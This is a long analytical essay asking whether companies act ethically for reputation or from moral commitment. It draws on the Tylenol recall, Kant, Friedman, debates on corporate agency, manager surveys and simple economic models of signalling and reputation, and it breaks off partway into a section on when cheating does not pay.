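# Is Corporate Ethics Driven by Reputation or by Moral Commitment?

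## What the question asks

Corporate ethics concerns how companies treat the people and places their business affects, including customers, workers, suppliers, neighbours and the natural environment. Researchers use the term corporate social responsibility, or CSR, for what a company does, or says it does, for others beyond what the law requires. A manufacturer that cleans its waste water more thoroughly than its permit demands practises CSR, and so does a bank that announces a fund for local schools. Economists, philosophers and management scholars have disagreed for more than half a century about why companies do this. Some hold that companies act ethically because it is profitable, mainly because it protects their reputation, meaning what outsiders believe about their conduct. Others hold that at least some companies keep to a moral standard because they think it right, and would do so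 even at a loss.

The disagreement matters in practice because governments leave a good deal to self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or an industry sets, checks and enforces for itself. Anyone who relies on such rules has reason to ask what would make a company follow them when breaking them would be profitable.

### One recall, more than one motive

In September 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in the Chicago area, and seven people died. Tylenol was made by McNeil Consumer Products, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Moore (1982) reconstructed the company's response in *The fight to save Tylenol*, published in *Fortune* two months later. Within a day the company learned that the poisoned capsules came from two different factories, which made an accident or a crime in its own plants very unlikely. Johnson & Johnson's chairman, James Burke, nevertheless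 began to argue for a recall of all Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules. He met the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in Washington, and both advised him against acting in haste. The FBI thought a recall would tell the poisoner that he was winning, and the FDA thought it might cause more alarm than it relieved. A day later, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, the FDA agreed to a recall. The company took back 31 million bottles with a retail value of over $100 million.

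Burke had wanted the recall before the regulator did, and his company paid heavily for it, with quarterly earnings falling to 51 cents a share from 78 cents a year earlier. He told Moore that it was hard to convince McNeil's managers that "we didn't care what it cost to fix the problem." Johnson & Johnson's *Our Credo*, which its chairman Robert Wood Johnson wrote in 1943, puts the company's first responsibility to the patients, doctors, nurses and parents who use its products, and its last to the stockholders. Both the recall and the credo are consistent with a company acting on principle.

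Johnson & Johnson's Tylenol recall fits a company guarding its name about as well as it fits one acting on moral commitment. Tylenol held 35% of a $1-billion market and brought in an estimated 15% to 20% of the company's profits, and James Burke, the chief executive, said that trust had built the brand. He also worried about the parent company, which lent its name to only a few products, such as Band-Aids and baby goods. Before the poisonings, fewer than 1% of consumers knew that Johnson & Johnson made Tylenol; afterwards, more than 47% did. Alan Hilburg, who advised the company for a public relations firm, remembered concluding that the public would judge it on its response and not on the cause (Retail Brew, *Total recall*, 2022). Spending $100 million on a recall could make sense for a company that had expected half a billion dollars in Tylenol sales the following year.

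The Credo does not help decide between these readings, since the company presents it as both a moral compass and a recipe for business success. In its last sentence, the company promises stockholders a fair return if it honours the duties listed earlier. Managers who sincerely expect duty and profit to coincide will act the same way whichever motivates them.

In *Corporate Moral Motivation*, the philosopher Chris MacDonald (2019) distinguishes an intention, which is a plan to do something, from a motive, which is a reason for doing it. Someone who throws a canoe paddle to a drowning man may intend to save him, and the motive may be that the man is a friend or owes the thrower money. MacDonald's business example is Walmart, which displayed energy-saving light bulbs prominently at a low price. Walmart plainly intended to sell a lot of bulbs, but its motive could have been to help the environment,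 placate critics or profit from a fashion for sustainability. Similarly, an outsider can be fairly sure that Burke intended to get the capsules off the shelves, but much less sure why.

The two explanations imply different things about how the company would have acted in other circumstances. A company has an instrumental motive if it does the right thing because this serves its profit, its reputation or its protection from regulation. Philosophers dispute whether a company, which has no mind in the ordinary sense, can have motives at all. Moral commitment is a disposition to keep a standard even when reputation, law and profit do not reward it. A committed company need not lose money, but it would keep the standard even if it did. A good deed that turns out to be profitable is therefore no evidence against commitment, and a large expense is only weak evidence for it if the company expected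 to earn the money back. A better test would be how Johnson & Johnson would have acted if its brand had been dying, or if nobody could have traced the deaths to its capsules, but neither situation occurred.

### From motive to trust

Arguments about corporate motives often fail to distinguish two claims. The descriptive claim is that companies behave ethically mainly to protect their reputation and profits. The practical claim is that nobody should therefore trust them to regulate themselves. A critic who dismisses a company's new code of conduct as public relations usually means both.

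The practical claim requires more than the descriptive claim establishes. First, self-interest and good conduct must conflict in the cases that matter. If a company reliably lost more from breaking its own rules than it gained, it would keep them even if it were wholly selfish. Whether it does lose more depends on how much the breach was worth, whether anyone finds out, and whether those who find out are customers or lenders who can punish it or neighbours of the plant who buy nothing from it. Second, a company that acts mainly for profit may still have some moral commitment, and the practical claim holds only if that commitment is too weak to matter when good conduct is no longer rewarded. Third, the practical claim depends on how self-regulation compares with the alternatives. Inspectors miss things and legislators can be slow or captured, so even poor self-regulation might do better than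 the available alternative in a particular industry.

Even proof that a company's moral commitment is sincere would not be enough reason to trust it to regulate itself. The company would also need to be competent and able to withstand competition. It can be fully committed to safety and still misjudge what is safe, or it can hold to a costly standard and lose its market to rivals that do not.

### Kant's merchant

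Immanuel Kant gave the problem its classic form in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that even a child is not overcharged. The merchant's customers get honest service, but Kant denies that this shows he acts from duty or from principles of honesty, because "his advantage required it". Kant sees no reason to credit him with affection for his customers either. The merchant acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, and for Kant only action from duty has moral worth. The philosopher Velleman restates the example with two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One does so because he wants to attract more customers, while the other would prefer to shortchange people and refrains solely because it is forbidden.

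This can be read as a point about praise, which a customer may reasonably not care about, but Kant also makes a point that bears on trust. He writes that conformity with the moral law that is not for the law's sake is "contingent and precarious", because a non-moral ground will now and then produce right actions but more often wrong ones. He returns to this when discussing whether a person in difficulties may make a promise that he does not mean to keep. Prudence usually advises against it, since losing other people's trust may outweigh what the lie gains. But he observes that departing from prudence can sometimes be very advantageous, whereas departing from duty is always wrong. A person who is honest out of prudence therefore has a reason to be honest only as long as honesty is to his advantage.

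Kant places his prudent merchant where there is much commercial traffic, so a reputation for cheating children would spread. If the shop stood on a roadside where no customer came twice, the merchant would no longer have that reason to keep a fixed price, though he might keep it from habit. Kant's "more often" is a guess about frequency, and he offers no evidence for it. In a busy market with watchful customers, prudence might produce honest service nearly every time. How precarious instrumental honesty is depends on how many businesses resemble the busy shop and how many the roadside one, a factual question that an analysis of duty cannot settle.

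Moral commitment as defined above is also less demanding than Kant's duty. A family firm that looked after its town out of affection, and would do so at a loss, would count as committed, although Kant would deny its actions moral worth. People who depend on the firm mainly need its concern for them to last when the rewards stop.

### Friedman's cloak

The best-known defence of instrumental conduct comes from the economist Milton Friedman. His *New York Times* essay *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) starts from the premise that only people can have responsibilities. A corporate executive works for the company's owners and owes it to them to run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Friedman argues that if the executive's "social responsibility" means anything, it must mean acting against the owners' interest, for example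 by spending more on pollution control than either the company's interest or the law calls for. The executive would then be spending other people's money. In effect, he would be levying a tax and deciding how to use the proceeds, which is a job for elected government and one his career has not taught him to do. The objection does not apply to a proprietor who gives up part of his own profit, because that money is his.

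Friedman adds that businessmen often use the phrase "social responsibility" as a "cloak" for spending that the company has good commercial reasons to undertake. A large employer in a small town may pay for local amenities because they attract better workers, hold down the wage bill and reduce pilferage and sabotage. Friedman doesn't object to such spending, which he notes also brings goodwill as a by-product, but the label bothers him. He calls it "hypocritical window dressing", admires owners who disdain it as close to fraud, and thinks it encourages the belief that the pursuit of profit is wicked. He still declines to ask executives to give it up, because asking them to do so for the good of a free society would itself be a call for social responsibility.

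On Friedman's view, CSR that serves the company is legitimate, though its moral language is decoration, and an executive has no right to practice CSR that does not. He also suggests that the second kind will be rare, because stockholders will dismiss an executive who practices it, and customers and workers will leave for less scrupulous firms. This argument is descriptive, and could hold even if he were wrong about what executives owe. Friedman therefore comes close to the descriptive claim but rejects the moral conclusion usually drawn from it. He wants companies to pursue profit, and would leave goals such as cleaner air to taxes and laws that voters have approved.

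Elrick and Thies, who reconsider Friedman's argument half a century on, point out that the famous headline about increasing profits omits the rest of his sentence, which requires a business to stay within "the rules of the game" and compete without deception or fraud. Friedman presents these rules as limits on the search for profit, but an executive who avoided fraud only where he expected to be caught would be treating them as one more cost. Friedman's doctrine therefore seems to need a minimal moral commitment of its own, and he does not explain in the essay what would hold an executive to ethical custom when breaking it was profitable and legal.

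### Duties to those a company affects

The main rival to Friedman's position is the stakeholder view, on which a company owes duties to everyone its conduct affects, including employees, customers, suppliers and the surrounding community, as well as to its shareholders. The order of responsibilities in Johnson & Johnson's Credo reflects this view, though the Credo was written decades before most managers had heard the term "stakeholder". The main dispute is whether the profits belong to the shareholders free of prior claims, as Friedman's comparison with taxation requires. If a factory owes its neighbours clean water whether or not the law says so, an executive who pays for a better filter is meeting an obligation the company already had, and takes nothing from the shareholders.

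In practice the two positions can recommend much the same conduct, since Friedman allows for ethical custom and for spending that pays off in the long run. Boise State's textbook chapter *Who is Milton Friedman* warns that the contrast may be exaggerated. The stakeholder view is about what companies owe, so it leaves open why they act. Someone can believe that companies have duties to their neighbours but doubt that many act on them, and a company can treat its stakeholders well because happy stakeholders are good for business.

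What drives corporate ethics may vary by company. Jones, Felps and Bigley (2007) arrange company cultures on a scale of five types. At one end are amoral cultures, in which individuals look after themselves. Further along are cultures with a limited morality, which advance the interests of shareholders, and at the far end are cultures that show concern for all stakeholders. Friedman's faithful executive has a narrow moral position on this scale, since he serves people other than himself.

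### Three families of motive, and the law

Research on corporate social responsibility (CSR) commonly divides motives more finely than into reputation and moral commitment. In the 2007 theoretical article *Putting the s back in corporate social responsibility*, Aguilera Vaqués, Rupp and colleagues argue that many actors press companies to take up CSR, and sort these actors' motives into instrumental, relational and moral ones. Instrumental motives concern self-interest, relational motives concern belonging and good standing with others, and moral motives concern what is right. A company acts from a relational motive, for example, when it adopts a code because its peers have or because it wants its community to accept it as legitimate. Individuals can have the same three kinds of motive. An employee may favour a fair-trade policy because a fair employer is likely to treat her fairly too, because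 she likes belonging to a respected firm, or because she objects to exploitation.

Relational motives, such as the desire for acceptance, do not fit neatly under either reputation or moral commitment. A company that wants acceptance may spend money to gain it without expecting any profit, as a morally committed company might. But acceptance depends on what others see, so this motive, like concern for reputation, does not influence conduct that no one observes. For predicting unobserved conduct, relational motives therefore belong with reputation.

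Fear of the law is a fourth explanation, and it can lead to the same behavior as the others. MacDonald imagines a drug company that changes its sales practices under threat of prosecution, although all its staff find them acceptable. No one there need have considered customers' opinions or right and wrong. Legal pressure can also lie behind a product recall that looks voluntary. eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the federal food and drug rules, defines a recall as the removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers illegal and against which it would take legal action, such as seizure. A related provision, which FindLaw reproduces, describes a recall as a voluntary action that takes place because firms carry out their responsibility to protect the public. Both descriptions can be true of the same recall. The FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart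 C* (2022) also reminds firms that they have a legal duty to report certain problems with products already on sale. A company that acts before any official asks may only be doing what it expects to be made to do. This explanation is weaker than usual in the Tylenol case, since the FDA at first advised against the wide recall, though the company could still have feared lawsuits from bereaved families.

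Studies of reputation therefore have to separate the law's penalties from the market's. When a company's misconduct comes to light, it may pay fines, damages and legal fees, and it may also lose customers or have to offer lenders and suppliers better terms. Only the lost customers and less favorable terms reflect reputation, so a researcher who counts all the losses will wrongly attribute legal penalties to it. MacDonald argues that regulators also need to know what motivates companies in order to choose the right measures. Publishing inspection results may discipline a company that worries about its reputation, but will do little to one whose buyers never read them.

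## What a company's moral motive would be, and how outsiders could detect it

A regulator who chooses between fines and bad publicity based on what motivates a company assumes that the company has motives. People seem to assume the same when they say that Costco treats its employees well or that BP harmed the Gulf of Mexico, two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*. They seem to mean the firms themselves, though they may only be using shorthand for certain people who work there. Friedman thought something like this when he held that only people can have responsibilities. If he was right, a company's moral commitment is really its managers' commitment, and the company loses it when they leave.

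### Whether a company can intend anything

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether companies can be blamed, but their dispute also bears on motives, because only something that can act and intend can have a reason for acting. The modern debate started with Peter French's *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). French's first premise, which covers both people and companies, is that an agent is accountable for an event only if it intended the event or the act that directly caused it. He then describes a corporation's "internal decision structure", which consists of a chart of posts and levels of authority, along with rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own.

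If a worker tips solvent into a river because he can't be bothered to drive to the depot, he has acted for himself. But suppose a plant manager proposes the dumping, the operations director works out the savings, and the board approves the plan under its usual procedure. On French's account, the company has then dumped the solvent for corporate reasons, which may differ from the private reasons of every director who voted. French concluded that companies act intentionally and are therefore morally responsible for what they do, and he called them "full-fledged" moral persons.

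Manuel Velasquez accepts that companies can act but denies that they are morally responsible for what they do. In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), he argues that responsibility for a deliberate act belongs to whoever originated it. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, that agent must have formed the mental intention or plan to bring the act about, and must have acted on it intentionally. He thinks a company fails this requirement because its acts come about only through the acts of its members. In the solvent case, a manager proposed, directors voted and somebody opened a valve, so on his view the company itself originated nothing.

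French's supporters reply that no single person on the list dumped the solvent as a matter of policy, so the company must be a separate agent. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez traces this core argument to the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A crowd can surround a building although no member of it can, and nobody infers that a separate being did the surrounding. Likewise, the fact that no director dumped the solvent alone doesn't show that there is a separate agent. By 1995 French had dropped the claim that companies are moral persons, though he still held that they are moral agents.

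Denis Arnold's *Corporate Moral Agency* (2006) defends French's view that companies can have intentions. If an intention is a mental state built from beliefs and desires, companies probably lack intentions, and French admits that they may not have beliefs or desires. According to MacDonald, Arnold thinks French doesn't need them, because agency can consist in the ability to form plans. Arnold draws here on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as plans. A company that has set a budget for a new filter, hired a contractor and arranged a shutdown for the installation has a plan, and its later decisions have to fit round it. On this account, the company has an intention whether or not anything inside it feels like intending.

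Velasquez can still object that people make the plan. List and Pettit, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, answer that a group's decision can differ from its members' decisions. Their argument uses the discursive dilemma, which can arise even on a board of three. The directors have agreed to fit a filter if the discharge harms the river and the filter would work. The first director believes both things. The second believes that the discharge does harm but that the filter would fail. The third believes that the filter would work but that the discharge does no harm. If the board votes on each question separately, two of the three directors say the discharge does harm and two say the filter would work, so the company fits the filter. If they vote directly on fitting it, two of the three vote against. Voting on each question separately therefore leads the company to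 do something that most of its directors think it should not do.

This seems to me the best case for treating the company as an agent in its own right, at least for some purposes.

A defender of Velasquez can reply that the directors chose the voting procedure, so its results originate with them. Other philosophers have shifted the debate from intention to emotion. Sepinwall holds that only something capable of emotion can be morally responsible, and Björnsson and Hess reply that a company might have states that function as emotions do even if it feels nothing.

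Even if French and Arnold are right that companies can have intentions, that does not settle the dispute about corporate ethics, which concerns motives. The plan to fit the filter has the same budget and contractor whether the company wants to spare the neighbours or prevent a bad headline. MacDonald expects that something like Arnold's defence would work for motives, but he says it would need a clear analysis of what a corporate motive is, and he finds no agreed one.

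Philosophers also disagree about how much the answer matters. Hasnas argues that it matters very little, since the public can demand restitution from a firm, condemn its culture and regulate it without deciding whether the firm itself is to blame. List and Pettit, and Phillips before them, think it matters when a company does wrong but no individual in it is responsible. More recently, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm base moral agency on relationships and communication, and give less weight to a company's ability to find moral reasons for itself. For someone deciding whether to rely on a company, predicting its behavior matters more than assigning blame, and may require a less demanding notion of motive than philosophers have been looking for.

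### Seven reasons for recycled paper

MacDonald considers several things a corporate motive might be: a set of policies, a scheme of incentives for employees, or enough employees or directors who have the motive themselves. Written policy is the easiest to inspect, but people often depart from it. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after accounting fraud, had the stated goal of maximising shareholder value, but that goal does not explain its accounting schemes. MacDonald says an explanation has to include the egos and motives of executives such as Andrew Fastow and Jeffrey Skilling. Adding up individual motives does not work well either, unless someone can say how to add them.

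His main example is a greeting-card company that switches to fully recycled paper after long internal consultation, with the support of everyone who matters. Reporters ask seven insiders why, and all answer honestly. The chief executive says it will be part of her legacy. A senior board member expects long-term value, the vice-president for regulatory affairs wants to get ahead of the rules, the communications chief looks forward to a great press release, and the head of human resources thinks it will raise morale. One ordinary employee calls it the right thing to do, and another says that God gave us this Earth to protect.

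MacDonald concludes that "there simply is no answer" to what the company's motive is, even though outsiders in his example have all the information. An observer could draw a line of best fit through the seven replies, or point to a majority where there is one, but in many cases there may be nothing that anyone could call the corporate motive, even in principle. He compares this with asking for the American public's motive in electing Donald Trump. He still thinks that companies may be the kind of thing that can have motives. He suggests that such motives depend on facts about people, policies and procedures without reducing to them in any simple way, and that many different internal arrangements could produce the same motive.

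### Commitment as a disposition

There can be an answer to what the card company would do even when there is none to what its motive is. Suppose that the press loses interest, no regulation is expected, recycled paper becomes more expensive, and nothing on the cards tells buyers what they are made of. The communications chief then has no press release to write, and the regulatory and financial arguments no longer apply. The legacy and the gain in morale both depend on people knowing about the paper. Only the two ordinary employees still have their reasons. Whether the company keeps buying recycled paper depends on how much say they have, and in most companies they have very little. If those two people were the chief executive and the chair of the board, the company would probably keep using it.

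If moral commitment is defined as a disposition, it concerns what a company would do in conditions like these, and it doesn't require a corporate mind. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, and a chemist can establish this without assuming that salt has a mind. A company's disposition comes from its people, its rules and the way decisions pass between them, so French's account of corporate decision structures is useful even to readers who agree with Velasquez about blame. The card company's moral commitment depends on where moral reasons enter that structure.

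The definition is hard to apply in some cases. Some companies keep an unrewarded standard out of routine, because nobody has reviewed the purchasing rules in years. Such a company looks committed until someone reviews them, so the disposition should count as a moral motive only if it would persist after managers noticed how much they could save. A board may also be so evenly divided that the outcome depends on which members are absent from the vote, and then the company has only some probability of keeping the standard.

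A change of leadership is a harder case. Suppose the founder of a paint manufacturer owns all the shares and pays for better air filters than the law requires, and would do so even if nobody knew. Her successor cares only about earnings and removes the filters in his first year. The firm had the disposition under the founder, and MacDonald allows that in a very small firm the chief executive's motives are the firm's motives. It lacked the disposition under her successor. The definition therefore gives a clear answer at each date, but the answer for the founder's last year is of little use to a family buying a house beside the plant, who need to know how long the disposition will last.

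If the founder had written the filters into the company's articles, promoted managers who shared her view, and given a charitable foundation enough votes to block a change, her successor would have had to overcome all of that to remove the filters. He or she might have kept them without caring about the neighbours. The company would then have a commitment that its chief executive lacks. Trust in a company's commitment should extend about as far as the arrangements that produce it. A customer with a one-year contract can rely on the founder's character, but the neighbours have to look at the articles and the votes.

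### What managers say about their motives

The easiest way to learn why companies behave well is to ask the people who run them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Companies Practice Corporate Social Responsibility* combines almost 200 surveys of business leaders in more than 70 countries, including surveys by consultancies, governments and academics. It sorts motives into normative ones, based on the company's values or ethics, instrumental ones, based on benefits such as cheaper capital, and political ones, such as avoiding fines or calming activists. Normative motives rank higher than political ones about 83% of the time when both appear in the same survey, and higher than abstract instrumental ones 73% of the time.

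Among specific answers, however, respondents most often report improving the company's image, brand or reputation, which is an instrumental motive. Taken alone, it ranks above normative motives in almost two out of three comparisons. It comes first in rich and poor countries, in large and small firms, and among both senior managers and lower-level workers. The two findings are compatible because the instrumental category also contains many benefits that few respondents choose, which lower its average. The article concludes that companies practise CSR mainly to improve their images.

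That conclusion goes further than the surveys can support. A ranking shows which reasons managers are readiest to give, and a manager can truthfully give several. Moral answers are also weak evidence because customers want companies to have good motives, which gives a company that cares only about its image a strong incentive to profess good values. Answers about image are somewhat more credible because they are less flattering. Neither kind of answer shows whether the company would keep its policy if it no longer helped its image.

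Peggy Brønn and Deborah Vidaver-Cohen (2009) asked managers what motivates corporate "social initiatives". MacDonald reports that the strongest reasons they found were an interest in a better corporate image and a desire to show moral leadership in public. The second is hard to classify as moral or reputational. It has moral content, but it also needs an audience, so a company moved by it might well lose interest in an initiative that nobody saw. MacDonald notes that this evidence came from interviews and is only as reliable as the managers' memories and candour.

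Managers can be wrong about their company's motives without lying. MacDonald notes that an insider may absorb the firm's dominant culture and repeat its official explanation in good faith. Psychologists have also described a false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how far others share their views. A manager subject to it will assume that the company acted for his own reasons. Outsiders tend to explain behaviour by lasting character even when the situation fully explains it, so they credit a company with a settled motive when it was only responding to circumstances.

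A better design compares what managers say with what their companies do. For *Strategic and Moral Motivation for Corporate Social Responsibility*, van de Ven and Graafland (2006) sent a questionnaire to 1,518 Dutch firms in construction, metal manufacturing, financial services and wholesale trade, and received 111 replies. Managers rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that their firm's CSR efforts would help its long-term financial results (the strategic view) and that businesses have a duty to society to behave responsibly (the moral view). They also reported on 31 company practices, such as health and safety instruction, complaints procedures, environmental reporting and ethics training.

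Most managers agreed with both statements, about 74% with the strategic one and 81% with the moral one. The researchers then correlated each view with the reported practices, controlling for the firm's size and sector. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Practices concerning | Moral view | Strategic view |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 practices | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Employees | 0.44 | 0.29 |
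| Customers | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Codes, reports and similar instruments | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Society at large | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| Competitors | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Suppliers | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Van de Ven and Graafland conclude that moral conviction drives CSR more than the expectation of profit does. This runs against the usual cynicism, but several things weaken the result. Only 7% of the firms replied, and the researchers think firms already active in CSR were more likely to reply. The same managers gave the opinions and reported their firms' conduct, so a manager inclined to think well of his firm would give higher answers on both. The researchers respond that the questionnaire was anonymous and that many firms gave themselves low marks, for instance on ethics committees. This makes deliberate boasting less likely, but managers could still have flattered their firms without meaning to. Causation may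 also run the other way, if firms that already do a lot of CSR come to describe it as a duty.

The statements miss part of the question, because a manager can believe that CSR pays and still practise it for other reasons, or believe that businesses have duties while working for a firm that neglects them. A correlation of 0.35 also leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation between firms unexplained. The figures for customers are perhaps the most useful. Customers can see how a firm treats them and can leave, and they are the only group for which the strategic view correlated more strongly with conduct than the moral view did. For society at large, where the people affected often have no dealings with the firm, the expectation of profit had no positive relation with conduct. The moral view had a small positive relation that was not statistically significant.

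### A decision rule

If managers' answers settle so little, outsiders have to infer commitment from conduct, and for that they need an account of how the motives combine. The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), supply one for individuals who give, volunteer or vote. They took up companies in a later article, *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010). In their model a person chooses how much of a good deed to do, written *a*, so as to make the following sum as large as possible:

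(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + x·[γ_a·E(v_a) − γ_y·E(v_y)]

Here v_a is how much the person cares about the deed itself, v_y is how much he cares about money, y is the payment for each unit of the deed, and C(a) is its cost. The part in square brackets is reputation. E(v_a) and E(v_y) are what observers believe about his public spirit and his greed after seeing what he did and what he received for it, and the two γ terms measure how much he minds looking selfish or greedy. The factor x measures visibility, including the chance that others observe the deed, how many hear of it and how long the record lasts.

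For most of what follows, a much cruder version will do. Let a company face a single yes-or-no choice, such as whether to fit the filter, and let it act if

v + xR ≥ c

where v is the value it puts on the act itself, R the reputational reward for acting if the whole audience sees it, x the share of the audience that can observe, and c the cost after any direct savings. All the amounts are in the same unit, say millions of dollars. For a company, v can simply mean the highest price it would pay for the act if nobody rewarded it, which is the disposition defined above expressed as a sum of money. This reading does not require the company to have feelings about filters.

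Suppose a filter costs 10. Firm A values fitting it at 12 and would gain 5 in reputation if everyone could see it. Firm B values fitting it at 2 and would gain 12 in reputation. When everyone can see, A's total benefit is 17 and B's is 14, so both fit the filter and an observer cannot tell them apart. If only a fifth of the audience can see, A's benefit falls to 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 13, and it still fits the filter. B's falls to 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.4, and it does not. B stops fitting the filter once fewer than two-thirds of the audience can see. A would fit it even with no audience, because it values doing so at more than the cost.

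B still has a little commitment. It would fit a filter that cost 2 or less even in complete secrecy, and a company like it might behave impeccably in small matters for years. Commitment in this rule is a matter of how much a company would spend unseen, and even A would not fit an unseen filter that cost 13. Someone who holds a standard as an absolute duty would have an unlimited v, but few companies are likely to have one. Calling a company committed therefore means little without some idea of the costs it will face.

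### Three ways to tell the firms apart

Outsiders cannot see v, but they can sometimes see what a company chooses when one of the other quantities changes. The rule gives three tests: remove the observers, raise the cost, or reverse the public pressure. The table applies each test to the two firms, starting from the case in which both act.

| Situation | Firm A (v = 12, R = 5) | Firm B (v = 2, R = 12) |
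|---|---|---|
| Everyone observes, cost 10 | 17: acts | 14: acts |
| A fifth of the audience observes, cost 10 | 13: acts | 4.4: does not act |
| Everyone observes, cost 15 | 17: acts | 14: does not act |
| Everyone observes, the public punishes the act by 1, cost 10 | 11: acts | 1: does not act |

The most direct test is to remove the observers, since that weakens the reputational motive, however strong it is. Bénabou and Tirole cite the example of Switzerland, where the introduction of postal voting made voting easier but also meant that neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Patricia Funk (2005) found that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communes, where neighbours had presumably noticed most.

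One test of a company's moral motive is whether it behaves well when it expects not to be found out. The test depends on the company's own estimate of that risk, which may stay high if managers fear a leak from their staff. Hiding an act from the public usually hides it from inspectors too, so fear of bad publicity or legal penalties usually can't explain good behavior that goes unseen. If a company behaves badly unseen, either fear may explain its good behavior in public. The test also requires that the company could save money by behaving badly. Leaving a filter on when no one can see shows very little if the filter is already installed and costs almost nothing to run.

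A higher cost reveals commitment only if it exceeds the reputational reward. A third firm with v = 2 and R = 20 would pass the test at a cost of 15, although it cares no more about the river than B does. Rearranging the rule shows that a company that acts must have a v of at least c − xR, and a company that refuses must have a v below that. An outsider who can estimate the cost and the reward can therefore set a minimum for the commitment of a company that acts and a maximum for one that refuses.

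Reversing the pressure means watching what a company does when its audience begins to punish what it used to praise, for example when customers or politicians turn against a policy they had demanded. R then becomes negative. Continuing the act in public is strong evidence of commitment, because the company bears both the expense of the act and the public's penalty. Stopping is weaker evidence that commitment is absent. If the public punished the filter by 5, firm A's total would drop to 7 and A would remove it, though it would have kept it if nobody were looking. A might also fit the filter and say nothing about it. If only a fifth of the audience noticed, the penalty would fall to 1, the total would be 11, and the filter would stay. A company that goes quiet about a policy may therefore have abandoned it or may be protecting it, and outsiders can tell which only from its conduct.

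A further difficulty for all three tests is that a company may avoid learning what its conduct does. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Jason Dana and colleagues in which people could choose not to know how their choices affected others. Many apparent altruists chose ignorance and then acted selfishly. A manufacturer that never measures its discharge can keep a sincere policy against harming the river at no expense. Its v might be large if the board saw the figures, but without them the river doesn't benefit.

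### Costly signals and profitable sacrifices

Committed companies have a reason to prove their commitment, and they usually do it by spending money. A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted company would not find it worth the cost. Suppose an audience gives a reward worth 12 to any firm it believes is committed, and that committed firms value the act itself (v) at 12 while other firms value it at 2. If the act costs 10, every firm does it, and the audience learns nothing. If it costs 15, uncommitted firms don't act because they would gain only 14 in total, while committed firms do because they would gain 24. Any cost between 14 and 24 would separate the two groups.

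The signal can stop working once the public understands it. If people learn that only committed firms pay 15, they may trust those firms more, raising the reward to 14. An uncommitted firm then stands to gain 16 in total, so it pays the 15 and is trusted too. To keep such firms out, the required spending has to rise with the reward, and the extra spending may not benefit anyone. Bénabou and Tirole describe a similar waste when charities compete to offer donors chances for conspicuous sacrifice, which can lower social welfare without increasing the supply of public goods.

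A sacrifice that a company expects to profit from is therefore weak evidence of a moral motive. By the formula above, Johnson & Johnson's minimum v is the cost of the Tylenol recall minus the future profits the company expected the recall to save. If managers expected to save more than they spent, the minimum is below zero. Because the calculation uses what managers expected at the time, a recall they thought would pay for itself remains weak evidence even if it later turns out to be a loss.

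In Bénabou and Tirole's fuller model, observers discount such acts because they can see other possible motives. The crude rule treats R as fixed, but in the model it depends on what people infer about motives. Paying someone for a good deed makes others doubt why they did it. Heavy publicity can do the same where people differ in how much they care about their image. Anonymous gifts, which usually make up less than 1% of all donations, are the most admired. In some settings the doubt is strong enough that a reward reduces the total amount of good done. In one experiment, schoolchildren collected less for charity when they were paid a share of what they collected. Van de Ven and Graafland apply this to companies and warn that telling managers how well CSR pays may drive out their belief that it is a duty.

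The amount a company spends on an act is a poor guide to how strongly the act signals commitment. The signal depends on how much more the act would cost a company that does not mean to keep its word than one that does. Suppose a paint manufacturer gives its neighbours the right to test the air at any hour, without notice. This costs the company almost nothing if it keeps its filters running. If it had planned to switch them off at night, it would have to give up the saving or accept being caught. The offer loses most of its value as a signal if the company can choose the hour, or can withdraw the right when the results become embarrassing.

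## Which kinds of wrongdoing reputation punishes

A company with no moral motive may still behave well if its reputation is worth more to it than anything it could gain by cheating. Economists have tried to measure what companies lose when their misconduct comes to light. These losses vary greatly, depending mainly on whether the company wronged the people it trades with or someone else.

### Reputation as a sum of money

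Much of this research builds on a theory that the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler published in 1981. Suppose, for example, that buyers cannot tell good paint from bad until it has been on the wall for a year. A tin of good paint costs 8 to make and a tin of bad paint costs 5. If competition has pushed the price down to 8, an honest manufacturer makes no profit, while one who secretly switches to bad paint makes 3 a tin until the buyers notice and leave. Losing them costs him nothing, because he made no profit from them when he sold good paint.

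The calculation changes if buyers pay 10. An honest manufacturer then earns 2 a year from a customer who buys one tin a year, and at an interest rate of 10% the profits from next year onwards are worth 20 today. By cheating he would gain an extra 3 this year and lose the 20. Buyers who want honest paint therefore have to pay more than it costs to make, in this example more than 8.30, so that the seller would lose more by cheating than he would gain. This works even if neither the buyers nor the manufacturer have moral views about cheating.

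The financial economist Jonathan Karpoff, who has measured reputational losses since the early 1990s, defines reputation as the value today, in money, of the better terms that customers, suppliers, lenders and investors give a company they trust. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. An unpopular company with terrible press has lost no reputation in Karpoff's sense if its customers keep paying the same prices and its bank charges the same interest. His definition lets researchers compare the reputation a company lost with what it gained by cheating, which is hard to do with a score from an opinion survey.

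### When cheating does not pay

Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance that others find out, L the value of the trade that the company would then lose, and F the legal penalty. A company that cares only about money, and weighs a risk by its average cost, will stay honest if

p(L + F) > G

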